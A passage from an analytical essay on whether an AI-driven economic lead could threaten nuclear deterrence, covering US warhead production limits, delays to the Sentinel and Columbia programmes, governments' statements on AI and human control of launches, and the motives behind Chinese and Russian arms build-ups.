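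Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles. The United States has nearly 2,000 warheads in storage, so it could begin a build-up fairly quickly. Once it had deployed those, it would need new plutonium cores to add more. Planners assign two warheads to each enemy silo, so the official goal of 80 cores a year would be enough to target 40 new silos each year. The recent output of fewer than ten cores a year would be enough for four at most.

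New missiles and submarines are late too. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate. Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the government expected to make a new decision on the programme by the end of 2026. Kristensen and Korda say Minuteman III will have to stay in service until at least 2050 and the first Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion through 2034, for an arsenal about the same size as today's.

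The United States has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates but little spare capacity to build nuclear weapons. Acton and Panda think an expansion would take decades even with unlimited money, partly because few people have the necessary skills. AI might ease the shortage of designers and engineers fairly early, but it would do less, at least at first, to speed up the construction of a plutonium plant. So a growth lead could exist for years before it produced many more warheads, which would give the lagging state time to respond.

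### Official statements on AI

No nuclear-armed government appears to have said publicly that a rival's lead in AI, or in AI-driven growth, threatens the survival of its deterrent. The 2025 joint statement by Xi and Putin, a natural place to raise this concern, covers missile defence, precision weapons and space weapons at length. Its one sentence on AI is about cooperation on military uses, mainly in talks on autonomous weapons (Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW, 2025).

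The analysts Acton and Panda suggest that China's use of AI in surveillance could threaten American nuclear forces, especially submarines, or at least appear to. American officials have not publicly endorsed this judgement.

The silence is weak evidence that governments feel safe, because an official who thought AI could find the country's submarines would have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried government would say so publicly 10 percent of the time and an unworried one never would. An observer who first saw a 50 percent chance that the government was worried should lower that only to about 47 percent after hearing nothing.

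Governments have said more about keeping people in control of nuclear launches. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes a growing international consensus on this principle, but points out that governments haven't agreed on definitions or ways to enforce it. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear commands now use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance and training, although secrecy makes this hard to check.

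These pledges of human control over nuclear launches address accidents and bad advice from machines. A state could keep its pledge and still lose its submarines to a rival with better sensors. But a lagging state that feared a disarming strike might want an automatic launch system, which the pledge would forbid. A government's willingness to make the pledge is therefore some evidence that it trusts its ability to retaliate after a first strike, but the evidence is weak because nobody can verify that it keeps its word.

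### Fear and other motives

The build-ups count against the strongest version of Waltz's view. China's leaders apparently did not think 200 warheads would always be enough. Russia has spent years developing ways around US missile defences, even though the United States has never shown that those defences would work against Russia. Both governments behave as if they must keep improving their deterrents for them to work against a capable rival.

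However, maintaining a nuclear deterrent is affordable. Even if each missile cost $100 million over its lifetime, 300 more would cost $30 billion, or about 0.15 percent of one year's output for an economy the size of China's (roughly $20 trillion). A state with a tenth of that output would have to spend 1.5 percent of a year's output, and could spread the cost over a decade. But China is a much stronger competitor than the lagging state in the tenfold case, so its success is weak evidence that a state with a stagnant economy could keep up with a leader whose output doubled every year.

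Other motives may matter more than fear. Acton and Panda expect Russia to match an American build-up partly because Moscow regards parity as politically important. Nuclear arms control is perhaps the only area where Washington treats Russia as an equal, so Russia would have a reason to keep a large arsenal even if a much smaller one were enough to deter. China may want an arsenal that suits its standing as a great power, or one that would discourage American intervention over Taiwan.

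Armed services and weapons makers also gain from new programmes. Kristensen and Korda note that the United States dismissed apparently workable and potentially much cheaper alternatives before approving Sentinel. This is consistent with bureaucratic interests influencing the decision, but doesn't prove that they did. In 1985 the Soviet Union presented many existing projects as its answer to Reagan's missile defence programme, and Russia may be doing something similar when it describes its new weapons as a response to American defences.

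What a state buys helps to distinguish these motives. Early warning and longer-range submarine missiles mostly make retaliation more certain, so fear for the second strike explains them well. Matching a rival's total number of warheads does more for status. Silos are harder to interpret. They are easy to find and increasingly easy to destroy, which makes them a strange choice for a government worried about its missiles surviving an attack, unless it plans to launch on warning or wants to make the attacker use two warheads on each silo.

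In the earlier comparison of speeds, a lagging state's safety depended on how fast it noticed a threat and how fast it could respond. Golden Dome shows that governments notice large construction projects almost at once and object before construction begins. They differ much more in how fast they can respond. China added about 400 warheads in five years, while Russia is still testing some of the weapons it announced in 2018. If an American growth lead produced a working shield within five years, China might have a response ready in time, but Russia would have to rely mostly on the weapons it already has.
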